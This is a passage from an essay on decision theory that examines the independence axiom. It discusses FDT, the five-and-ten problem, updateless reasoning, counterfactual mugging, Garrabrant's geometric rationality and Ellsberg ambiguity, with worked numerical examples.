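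FDT's answer to the psychopath button is less secure. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath means being disposed to do things like pressing the button. The output of the man's decision function then helps determine whether he is a psychopath, so under FDT he shouldn't press.

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* treats a similar case, Egan's murder lesion, differently. Someone is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, and 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Suppose almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost no one else does. An agent who follows causal decision theory and deliberates until their probability of shooting settles will shoot about a quarter of the time and average −7.5, which is worse than never shooting. The paper argues that the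 case is nevertheless not a counterexample to causal decision theory.

Levinstein and Soares point out that a lesion can't change what a fixed mathematical function returns, so it must sometimes override the function. In the version they work out, the chance of having the lesion is still 20% when the function determines the action. FDT therefore recommends shooting, which has an expected value of 0.2·(−30) + 0.8·10 = 2. If psychopathy were a brain condition of this kind, with a fixed probability of 1%, FDT would also recommend pressing the button, which would have an expected value of 8.9. Its more appealing advice therefore depends on what it means to be a psychopath.

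### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Ahmed's coin is a bad purchase for a causal agent because of its price. Tossing the coin can be ratifiable if it is free and both cities cost nothing to reach. Suppose the traveller has settled on the toss and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying, fleeing and tossing are then all worth 500, so the traveller has no reason to change plans.

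The same can work when one city costs more. Suppose fleeing costs $200, and the traveller can set the odds of the coin. Death can foresee those odds but not the result, and he picks his own city with the same odds. If the coin sends the traveller to Damascus with probability 0.6, Death is there with probability 0.6 too:

Stay: 1,000·0.4 = 400

Flee: 1,000·0.6 − 200 = 400

An expected-utility maximizer also values the toss at 400, because a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them. This step needs only betweenness, not the full independence axiom.

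Rank-dependent preferences need not satisfy betweenness. Suppose the traveller uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule (REU) with r(p) = p², and utility equals money. Staying is worth 1,000·0.4² = 160, and fleeing is worth −200 + 1,000·0.6² = 160. The toss has four possible results: a 24% chance of surviving in Damascus (1,000), a 24% chance of surviving in Aleppo (800), a 36% chance of dying in Damascus (0) and a 16% chance of dying in Aleppo (−200). Its value is

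−200 + 0.84²·200 + 0.48²·800 + 0.24²·200 = 136.96

| Option | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 400 | 160 |
| Flee | 400 | 160 |
| Toss the coin | 400 | 136.96 |

A traveller who has settled on the toss would rather go straight to either city, so the toss is not ratifiable. Changing the odds doesn't help. Because r is convex, any mixture that gives each city some chance is worth less than the better of the two cities, or less than both if they tie. But a traveller who settles on a city expects Death to be there, which makes the other city better, so no option is ratifiable.

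Game theory has the same problem. In *Equilibrium without Independence*, Crawford (1990) considers a game in which two players each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, one player wins a sum *a* from the other. If both choose the second, that same player wins *b*. If their choices differ, neither wins anything. One player therefore wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match, like Death and the traveller. If both players maximize expected utility, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, both players randomize. Crawford shows that no Nash equilibrium exists if *a* and *b* differ and at least one player considers a random mixture of two equally good options worse than either option.

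If a and b are equal, there is still an equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins, because neither can change the chances of winning. Similarly, when both cities are free and Death is equally likely to be in either, staying, fleeing and tossing a coin all give a 50% chance of survival, so the REU traveller has no objection to tossing the coin.

People differ in how they feel about mixtures. In one experiment that Crawford cites, 45% of the observations conflicted with expected utility's treatment of mixtures. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking to randomize and 41% with disliking it. Players who like randomizing cause no difficulty here, since they will do it willingly.

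Crawford's solution is an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which a player can choose one option for certain while the opponent is unsure which. Every finite game of the kind he studies has such an equilibrium if players' preferences are continuous. The solution works against an opponent who has to guess, but it doesn't help the traveller, because Death foresees any choice made without the coin.

The traveller could instead value the toss in stages. Each result of the coin leads to a prospect worth 160, so the toss is also worth 160 and becomes ratifiable again. But the traveller must then value the toss at 160 and a single lottery with the same final chances at 136.96. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, give conditions under which games have an equilibrium when players may distinguish between such lotteries.

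The instability also depends on combining the dislike of mixtures with CDT's causal supposition. A traveller who uses the same risk rule with EDT or FDT accounts for Death's response when scoring each option. Staying is then worth 0, fleeing −200 and the 60% coin 136.96. This traveller chooses a coin with odds close to 60% and has no reason to reconsider.

### The five-and-ten problem

In Death in Damascus, no single city is a stable choice. An agent that reasons about its own source code can have the opposite problem, in which a bad choice is self-confirming. Suppose a program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It can read its own code and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise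 it takes the $10.

This looks safe because the $10 bill is worth more. But let S be the statement "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find. The program then takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in ordinary logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
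3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program's proof system can verify this by examining the program's code.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, any standard proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

If the program searches for long enough, it will therefore find a proof of S and take the $5. The proof is valid, but the program is wrong to use S to predict what would happen if it took the $10, because S is true only because the program won't take the $10.

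The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. If an evidential agent is certain it won't take the $10, probabilities conditional on taking it are undefined, and a little uncertainty may not help. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the $10 only if cosmic rays had damaged it, so taking the $10 is evidence of damage. If the agent expects to pay $6 for repairs, the $10 seems worth only $4, and it takes the $5 instead.

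### Repairs

In one repair, the program first searches for a proof that it will not take a particular bill, and takes that bill at once if it finds one. A proof of S would lead to a proof that the program takes the $5 and not the $10. If the first search is long enough to find that second proof, the program takes the $10 and makes its conclusion false. A consistent system can't prove something false, so it contains no such proof of S. This blocks the argument from Löb's theorem but doesn't help an agent that relies on probabilities.

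Such an agent can instead choose at random once in a while. If it picks a bill at random one time in a hundred, then when it takes the $10, it will usually do so for a harmless reason and learn that the bill is worth $10. Soares and Fallenstein consider added uncertainty only a partial remedy. Random choice can mislead the agent when a predictor foresees deliberate choices but not random ones. In repeated Newcomb problems, an agent that usually takes both boxes and takes one only at random will usually find the opaque box empty and wrongly conclude that taking one box earns less than taking both.

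FDT tries to solve the problem directly by having the agent suppose that the function returns a different output, instead of reasoning from the fact that it won't. This would give the right answer about the $10 bill, but it requires an account of how to reason from mathematically impossible suppositions, which FDT still lacks.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop the assumption that a rational agent knows every logical and mathematical truth, which they point out leads to contradictions when the agent's environment can contain a description of the agent. In their theory, the agent learns over many decisions, using hypotheses that recommend options and predict their rewards. It must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted.

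If the agent faces the two bills repeatedly, the hypothesis that taking the $10 bill yields $10 will prove correct whenever the agent tests it. The agent therefore can't go on believing that the bill is worthless merely because it never takes it. But this protection depends on repeated experience, so it doesn't tell an agent what to do in a choice it faces only once, and the traveller who dies in Damascus can't learn from that choice. Tests that a predictor can't foresee can also mislead the agent in the same way as random choices.

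Oesterheld and colleagues also study games between such agents and prove a folk theorem, a type of result describing the many patterns of play that players can settle into when they meet repeatedly. Their theory therefore doesn't generally single out one way to play, even for agents that have learned all they can from experience.

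## Does choosing whole policies mean giving up independence?

Functional and updateless decision theory usually score policies by expected utility, so in that form they keep the independence axiom. But doubts about the axiom helped produce updateless decision theory. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai recalls writing up the theory in 2009, two months after a forum discussion about whether independence makes sense for someone who doesn't know where they are.

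People in that discussion and later ones have claimed that the axiom doesn't apply to some kinds of uncertainty, that updateless agents only appear to break it, or that these agents may rank policies in a way no utility function can represent. Only agents that rank policies in this last way give up independence.

### Not knowing where one is

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, rather than about what the world is like, as when someone wakes up without knowing what day it is. Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, argued that the axiom makes sense only for uncertainty about what the world is like, because only one possible world is actual and what would have happened in the others shouldn't affect what one wants in this one. But two places in the same world are both actual, and what happens at one can change the value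 of what happens at the other.

In Wei Dai's example, someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both want at least one of them to be immune. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The table shows the chance that at least one of them becomes immune.

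| | Copy gets A | Copy gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gets A | 50% | 100% |
| Original gets B | 100% | 50% |

The original and the copy think alike, so they press the same button, and they should press C. If we apply independence place by place, treating "I am the original" as an event with probability p, then whether it is better for the original to get A or B can't depend on what the copy gets. But it does depend on that, because A is better for the original if the copy gets B and worse if the copy gets A, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own.

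The difficulty disappears if each outcome describes what happens to both people. Pressing C then guarantees "someone is immune", while pressing A or B leads to a coin toss between that and "no one is immune", so expected utility recommends C. One commenter asked what was so interesting about the problem, restating it as a game with a "my room number" button in which two people in rooms 1 and 2 each win $100 if they press different numbers. Wei Dai replied that the solution never uses the probability of being in a particular room, although the standard approach to indexical uncertainty assigns such probabilities and averages over them. It is then unclear what people disagree about when they argue over the probability that they are living in a simulation.

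Another commenter gave an example with money. A player enters a room twice and forgets the first visit before the second, so she presses the same button both times. Each press of button X has a chance p of paying $100. Each press of button Y has the same chance of paying $150, but Y can pay only once. On average,

Two presses of X pay 200p

Two presses of Y pay 150·(2p − p²)

so X is better whenever p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, X pays $180 on average and Y pays $148.50. The player seems to prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 90% chance of $150. But this could be her second visit, and Y may already have paid, so a press of Y really has only a 49.5% chance of paying. Once we use the right probability, her choice agrees with expected utility.

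The absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, can mislead us in a similar way. A driver's route has two identical exits, and if she reaches the second, she won't remember passing the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If she drives on with probability q at each exit, her expected utility is 4q(1 − q) + q², which is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always driving on is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so an expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers to randomize. This is consistent with independence, though it may not seem so, because the axiom only rules out preferring a mixture of two policies to both of them. Mixing these two policies would mean choosing one at random at the start, which is worth at most 1. The driver does better by randomizing separately at each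 exit, which gives her a chance of driving past the first and taking the second.

These cases show that independence can't be applied to places within a world. They don't count against applying it to lotteries over whole worlds.

### Trade between possible worlds

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, thought the problem extended to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Nesov called independence an approximation that will break down as agents get better at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

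Nesov explained the point by counting. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two situations an agent will face, and the agent has three possible actions in each. It then has nine policies, and its preferences could in principle give each an unrelated value. If the result of each action depends only on how the coin landed, then under expected utility the value of a policy is the value of its action on heads plus the value of its action on tails, so six numbers determine all nine values. An agent that cares about how its actions in the two situations fit together may need nine separate numbers.

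Trade between worlds gives an agent a reason to consider both situations at once. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben will exist. Whichever one exists can produce either 1 unit of what they value or 3 units of what the other values. Each has an expected utility of ½·1 = 0.5 if both would produce what they value themselves, and ½·3 = 1.5 if both would produce what the other values.

One commenter objected that Ann can't benefit Ben in a world where he doesn't exist. Nesov replied that people care about what happens after their deaths, so Ben can care about a world without him. Another commenter pointed out that this is a prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds. Ann would get the most, 2, if she served herself while Ben also served her, so the trade works only if each can predict that the other will cooperate.

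Even if it works, the trade doesn't break independence. Ann and Ben both rank the joint policies by their own expected utilities, and both prefer the one where they help each other. What Ann should do in her world depends on what Ben would do in his, as in an ordinary two-player game. Wei Dai saw a more radical possibility, that agents who can trade this way might all adopt a single set of compromise preferences, which need not fit expected-utility theory.

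### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov had already proposed counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an updateless agent appears to violate independence. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent a prize Z, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent will never play again.

Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay. They already know the coin landed tails, so paying costs $100 and brings nothing. An updateless agent asks which policy was best before the toss, so it still gives the heads branch a weight of one half. With utility equal to money, the policy of paying is worth ½Z − ½·100 and refusing is worth 0. The table shows how the answer changes with the evaluation rule. It includes Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p², and an agent with $1,000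 whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth.

| Evaluation rule | The agent pays if | Smallest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear in money | ½Z − 50 > 0 | above $100 |
| Expected utility, log of wealth | ½log(900) + ½log(1,000 + Z) > log(1,000) | above $111.11 |
| REU, linear in money | −100 + ¼(Z + 100) > 0 | above $300 |

For a prize of $250, both expected-utility maximizers pay and the REU agent refuses, so deciding to choose whole policies doesn't determine which policy to choose.

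An updateless agent that ranks policies by expected utility satisfies independence, as any expected-utility maximizer does. It would rather keep $100 than give it away, yet it prefers the policy of giving the money away on tails. These preferences would violate independence if both policies had the same outcome on heads, because the axiom compares mixtures that share the same third prospect. But the policy of paying comes with Z on heads and the policy of refusing comes with nothing, so the axiom doesn't apply.

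A real violation of independence requires the other branch to stay the same. Suppose heads pays a fixed sum whatever the agent does, and on tails the agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The size of the fixed sum doesn't affect the choice of an updateless expected-utility maximizer, but it can affect the choice of an updateless REU agent, as the million on the white tickets did in the Allais gambles.

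This also explains why the best policy and the best later choice can differ in counterfactual mugging, even for an expected-utility maximizer. Usually each term in the sum depends only on what the agent does in that branch, so the best policy consists of the best action in each branch. But there, the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

Many commenters thought the agent should keep the $100. One of them treated writing a program before the toss and writing one after seeing tails as separate problems, and thought only the first program should pay. Nesov replied that the earlier program could have included anything we might write after the toss, as an instruction to carry out if the coin lands tails. This is true, but it doesn't show that we should evaluate the policy before the toss. The two sides disagree about when to evaluate a policy, and both can accept independence.

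### Does an updateless agent have any reason to accept the axiom?

Scott Garrabrant called expected utility maximization a mistake in a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, so these arguments shouldn't persuade it. Garrabrant thought people should have reconsidered utility theory after the discovery of updateless reasoning, but had failed to notice this. He claimed that rational agents don't need a utility function, not that they can't have one.

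This fairly describes the money pumps and Hammond's theorem, which rely on separability. An agent that chooses a policy and carries it out rejects separability whether it ranks policies by expected utility or in some other way.

Nesov added that an updateless agent only ever makes one decision, its choice of a policy. Coherence is a relation between several decisions, so it doesn't apply to a single one. Nesov didn't count this in favor of updateless reasoning, because some kind of coherence between an agent's actions seems valuable in itself.

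### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant's own theory, geometric rationality, ranks policies in a way that breaks independence. It treats an agent as having several parts, each with its own utility function U₁, U₂ and so on, on a scale from 0 to 1. The parts have weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The score of a lottery L is the weighted geometric average of the parts' expected utilities:

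V(L) = E_L(U₁)^w₁ × E_L(U₂)^w₂ × …

This is ordinary expected utility when there is one part. With several parts, multiplication keeps any part with positive weight from being ignored, because the score is zero if that part's expected utility is zero.

In Garrabrant's example, the agent is a married couple and each partner is a part of it. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like even more than Boston and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of getting it. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the ones in the first three rows below fit the story. With equal weights, the score is the square root of the product of the partners' utilities, so the options can be ranked by the product alone.

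| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. With an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob's prospects are already good and they want it to favor Alice. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates independence. The reversal happens whenever the chance of California is above 1/14, or about 7%.

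If California were impossible, the couple would prefer a lottery to choosing a city outright. A 45% chance of Atlanta and a 55% chance of Boston would have a product of 0.33, which is higher than the product for any of the three cities for certain. So the rule also violates betweenness, and it allows the preference of the parent who would rather toss a coin to decide who gets a gift.

Suppose the job falls through, and a trader offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple who made a new decision at this point would accept, but Garrabrant's couple refuse because they still take into account the worlds where Bob got California. They can do this even if they never discussed a fallback, by asking what they would have agreed on if they had.

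The story gives a better reason than the Allais gambles do to care about branches that did not happen. It is hard to see why a million dollars on a losing ticket should matter, but people do think that someone who had a good chance of getting their way can concede something else. Still, Bob ends up in the city he likes least in return for a chance of California that he didn't win, and one commenter thought it more natural to compensate whoever had the worse luck.

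We can build that idea into the rule by multiplying the partners' utilities within each outcome and then averaging. The policy is then worth 0.8·0.30 + 0.2·0.24 = 0.288 with Boston as the fallback and 0.8·0.30 + 0.2·0.20 = 0.28 with Atlanta. Boston is now better with or without California, and the couple maximize expected utility, with the product as their utility function. Caring about fairness therefore doesn't by itself violate independence. The violation comes from caring about how fairly chances, rather than results, are distributed.

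### Can a utility function represent the couple?

One critic suggested that the couple's utility function could depend on whether Bob gets the job offer. The couple would maximize Bob's utility if he gets it and Alice's if he doesn't. They would then choose California or Atlanta, as in the story, without violating independence. But if the offer had only a 5% chance, Garrabrant's rule would make Boston the better fallback, by 0.243 to 0.232. The couple's response to not getting the offer would therefore depend on how likely the offer had been, and the outcome would have to include that probability to represent all their choices.

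*On The Independence Axiom* raises the same worry about this kind of repair that Dreier raised about redescribing outcomes, that the axiom would no longer rule out any preferences. Broome's limit, which distinguishes outcomes only by differences it is rational to care about, might still allow this distinction. But a couple who count the earlier chance of an offer as part of where they live are including a feature of the lottery in the outcome.

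Other critics cited a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For Alice and Bob, a weighted sum favours Boston over Atlanta if Bob's weight is more than 7/6 of Alice's, whatever the chance of California.

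The theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence, so it can't show that they must satisfy it. Garrabrant's rule meets the condition about agreement, since anything better for one partner and no worse for the other raises the product. So a defender of the rule can accept the theorem and reject only the assumption of independence for the couple's preferences.

Suppose the partners could also compensate each other by transferring utility one to one. If California is impossible, they can move to Atlanta and Alice can transfer 0.65 to Bob, which leaves her with 0.35 and him with 0.85. Both are then better off than in Boston, so they choose Atlanta whether or not California is possible, and the reversal disappears. Garrabrant agrees that people who can do this should maximize the sum. He made the example a decision about where to live for the rest of their lives because it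 is hard to compensate someone for something that large.

Another objection is that a couple has no preferences, only a procedure for reaching decisions. Garrabrant replies by asking whether Bob has preferences either, since one person's wishes can also conflict. But treating several parties fairly doesn't always require an agent whose preferences violate independence. Wei Dai described two AIs that want to merge to avoid a war. One wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and the other wants to turn at least 60% into staples. If the merged AI maximized the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Wei Dai concluded that the merged AI might have to prefer tossing a coin between the goals to pursuing either one for certain. One commenter proposed that they toss the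 coin first and then build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. That AI would satisfy independence, and the fairness would come from the coin toss that decided what to build.

### Bargaining once

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, also multiplies utilities, but keeps the resulting agent within expected utility theory. The problem is how an updateless AI could learn what people value. Suppose its designers think it equally likely that people value rainbows and that they value puppies. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that, on either hypothesis, people care just as much about what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. An updateless AI then compares

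Always make rainbows: ½·(100 + 100) = 100

Find out what people value and make that: ½·100 + ½·90 = 95

so it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski instead treats the choice as a bargain between the two hypotheses. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from an agent that updates on what it learns, and the AI chooses the policy with the largest product of gains above that level. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the AI can't choose that policy. No policy here gives both hypotheses more than they would get from an AI that finds out what people value, so the bargain protects learning. The method has trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product is then never above zero, so the AI is indifferent even to changes that would help all the other hypotheses.

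No alternative to the chosen policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Such a policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses, though not necessarily the probabilities the designers believe. Demski therefore describes the approach, unlike Garrabrant's, as consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

The couple could similarly settle on equal weights while the job is still possible, and then maximize the sum of their utilities. The sums are 1.2 for Atlanta, 1.1 for Boston and 1.3 for California, so they go to California if Bob gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't. They do what Garrabrant recommends and satisfy independence. They would violate it only if they would have given Bob more than 7/6 of Alice's weight had California never been possible. An observer who sees only the policy they choose can't tell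 whether they satisfy independence.

### An argument for agents that choose complete plans

*Why you must maximize expected utility* (Fallenstein, 2012) gives an argument that seems to apply to updateless agents. Fallenstein imagines an AI that can survey every complete plan available to it, each a giant table that lists what to do in every situation. Its owner must write a formula for choosing among these plans. The AI will make only one choice, but the owner doesn't know which plans will be available, so the formula has to cover every possible set of them. This answers Nesov's point that a single decision has nothing to be coherent with, because the formula must be coherent across all the choices the AI might have faced.

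Fallenstein defends independence with a bet on a coin toss. Correctly calling heads wins $10,000, correctly calling tails wins $100, and a wrong call wins $1. There is a 3% chance that the organizer will cancel the bet and send the player a book instead. If the bet goes ahead, calling heads is better, and if it doesn't, the call makes no difference. The player should therefore call heads.

Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it just as likely, we should already consider the hypothesis more likely than we do. Similarly, if one result would make an action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, we should already find the action more attractive than we do.

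The rule about evidence holds because the probability of a hypothesis is the average of its probabilities after each possible result. The two sides dispute whether the value of an action must also be such an average. For the REU agent choosing between Allais's gambles, the value of an action is not an average of this kind.

An updateless agent can also follow Fallenstein's rule without satisfying independence. After learning that Bob didn't get the job, Garrabrant's couple find their policy as attractive as before, because they still evaluate it from their original standpoint. No result makes a policy more attractive to them, so the rule never requires them to revise their preferences. Fallenstein's argument for independence also requires the couple to compare Atlanta with Boston as if California had never been possible, the step Garrabrant's comment identifies.

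*On The Independence Axiom* accepts that Fallenstein's argument holds for an agent that surveys all possible histories at once, but replies that real agents make decisions over time. This concedes too much, because an agent that surveys every plan at once can rank the plans by REU or by Garrabrant's product and pick the best, and it will never face a later choice that conflicts with the ranking.

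Another of Fallenstein's arguments is harder for Garrabrant to answer. A consistent direction for steering the world should depend only on features of the world. The parent's assigning a child a 50% chance of getting a gift is such a feature, but the child's having had that chance is not. Fallenstein asks whether a parent who wants to toss a coin to decide who gets the gift would be just as happy to ask the children's unreliable old kindergarten teacher which child behaved better, if the parent thought either answer equally likely. Most parents would not, so they care about something other than the probabilities.

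The same test raises a problem in the case of Alice and Bob. Suppose the employer had already given the job to someone else when the couple made their estimate. Then Bob's 80% chance was only a mistaken belief, but under Garrabrant's rule it still counts as a benefit to him, so the couple goes to Atlanta.

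## What if the agent cannot assign probabilities?

Bob's 80% chance of getting the job was only the couple's estimate. Expected utility theory and the alternatives considered so far treat such an estimate exactly like the odds of a fair coin. But people often know too little to estimate a probability, and some of their choices are inconsistent with any probabilities they could assign.

### The Ellsberg urn

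An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random.

| Bet on | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, because they know that a third of the balls are red, while there may be no black ones. They also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. If they had a single probability for each colour, their choices would imply

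Red over black: P(red) > P(black)

Black or yellow over red or yellow: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

These contradict each other. All four bets have the same two prizes, so the value of money can't explain the pattern. Buchak's risk function can't explain it either, because it never gives a smaller probability more weight than a larger one. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

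The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the urn and called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and do not want to conform to Savage's axioms. Savage had revised his own Allais choices to fit his axioms, but when Ellsberg tested him on bets of this kind, Savage kept the choices that violated them.

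### Scoring an act by its worst probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, let the agent keep a whole set C of probability distributions. The agent works out an act's expected utility under each one and scores the act by the lowest:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Suppose winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0. Let b be the probability of drawing a black ball, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

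| Bet on | Chance of winning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent makes both common choices. An agent that considered only the worst outcome would be indifferent among all four bets, since each can lose.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with certainty-independence, which applies only when the agent mixes two acts with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery whatever the state. A constant act h has the same expected utility under every distribution in C, so

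V(chance a of f, otherwise h) = a·V(f) + (1 − a)·u(h)

and mixing with h can't change the order of two acts. Mixing with an uncertain act can, because the acts may hedge each other. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both score 0. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between them has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Full independence would require the toss to score 0 too.

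A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences satisfy certainty-independence, uncertainty aversion, completeness, transitivity, continuity and a dominance condition exactly when some set C and utility function u represent them in this way. The theory therefore does not fit the preferences of the minority of people who prefer bets with unknown odds. It also rules out the Allais choices, because certainty-independence still implies full independence for lotteries with known probabilities.

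Howard Raiffa used hedging to argue against Ellsberg in 1961. Suppose a coin decides which bet someone gets:

- Package 1: red on heads, black or yellow on tails
- Package 2: black on heads, red or yellow on tails

Someone with the common preferences prefers package 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Yet whatever colour the ball is, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so each gives an even chance of $100. A maxmin agent considers the packages equally good before the toss, but after the toss would pay to exchange its bet from package 2 for the matching bet from package 1. Gustafsson's second money pump exploits the same pattern in the Allais choices.

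### Is a precise probability more rational?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never heard either word must say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. One half seems neutral, but so does giving equal weight to four possibilities, which yields one quarter: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, the two classes do not overlap, or they overlap only in part. The person does not know enough to justify any particular number.

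The problem is more serious for a health official who must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents deaths from a virus but causes some deaths. No one knows the exact risks. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to make up probabilities and act on them as if they were known. Savage's axioms don't forbid this, because they require only that beliefs be consistent. A person who starts with zero probability that smoking is harmful can satisfy all the axioms and never learn otherwise.

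Gilboa and colleagues admit that the sure-thing principle is also very plausible, and conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational. They find the principle most compelling when the states occur naturally in the problem, as the yellow ball does. They find it less compelling when someone compares a bet on which party will hold the US presidency in six years with a bet on a coin. To show that preferring the coin breaks the principle, a critic has to use an event such as "a Democrat and heads, or a Republican and tails", which makes no difference to either bet.

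This is a good argument against inventing a precise number, but it doesn't show that an agent should judge acts by their worst case. The agent could also avoid inventing a number by taking a default option or admitting that it can't compare the acts. Also, the boundaries of a set of probabilities can be just as arbitrary as a single probability.

Worst-case scoring can also be absurdly cautious. If b might be 0, a bet that pays $1 million on a black ball scores the same as no bet, so the agent would rather have one cent. A smaller set of probabilities that excludes b = 0 avoids this. Ellsberg proposed combining an act's expected utility under the agent's best estimate with its worst expected utility. If each counts for half and the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, the bet on black scores ½·⅓ + ½·0 = 1/6. This is the same as applying the maxmin rule to a set in which b runs from 1/6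 to 1/2. The common choices only require the range to extend to both sides of 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't determine the range's width, so the set may reflect the agent's caution as well as its evidence.

### When learning reverses the choice

Suppose an agent that thinks b could be anything from 0 to 2/3 must choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". It plans to choose "black or yellow", which scores 2/3, while "red or yellow" scores 1/3. Before it chooses, someone reveals whether the ball is yellow.

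If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If not, the natural way to learn is to update every distribution in the set:

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1

P(black | not yellow) = b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3

Betting on red now scores 1/3 and betting on black scores 0, so the agent abandons its plan. If it foresees this, it assigns a value of 1/3 to looking first, because it will end up with "red or yellow", and a value of 2/3 to choosing without looking. With utility equal to money, it would then pay up to $33 to avoid free information.

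In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of probabilities to prevent such reversals. The set must be "rectangular", meaning that if the agent considers some probability of yellow possible, and some probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow, it must also consider the two possible together. The worst case for the whole bet then combines the worst cases after each observation, so the agent later makes the choice it planned.

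But the urn shows what this can cost. Let y be the probability of yellow and r the probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow. Then

P(red) = (1 − y)·r

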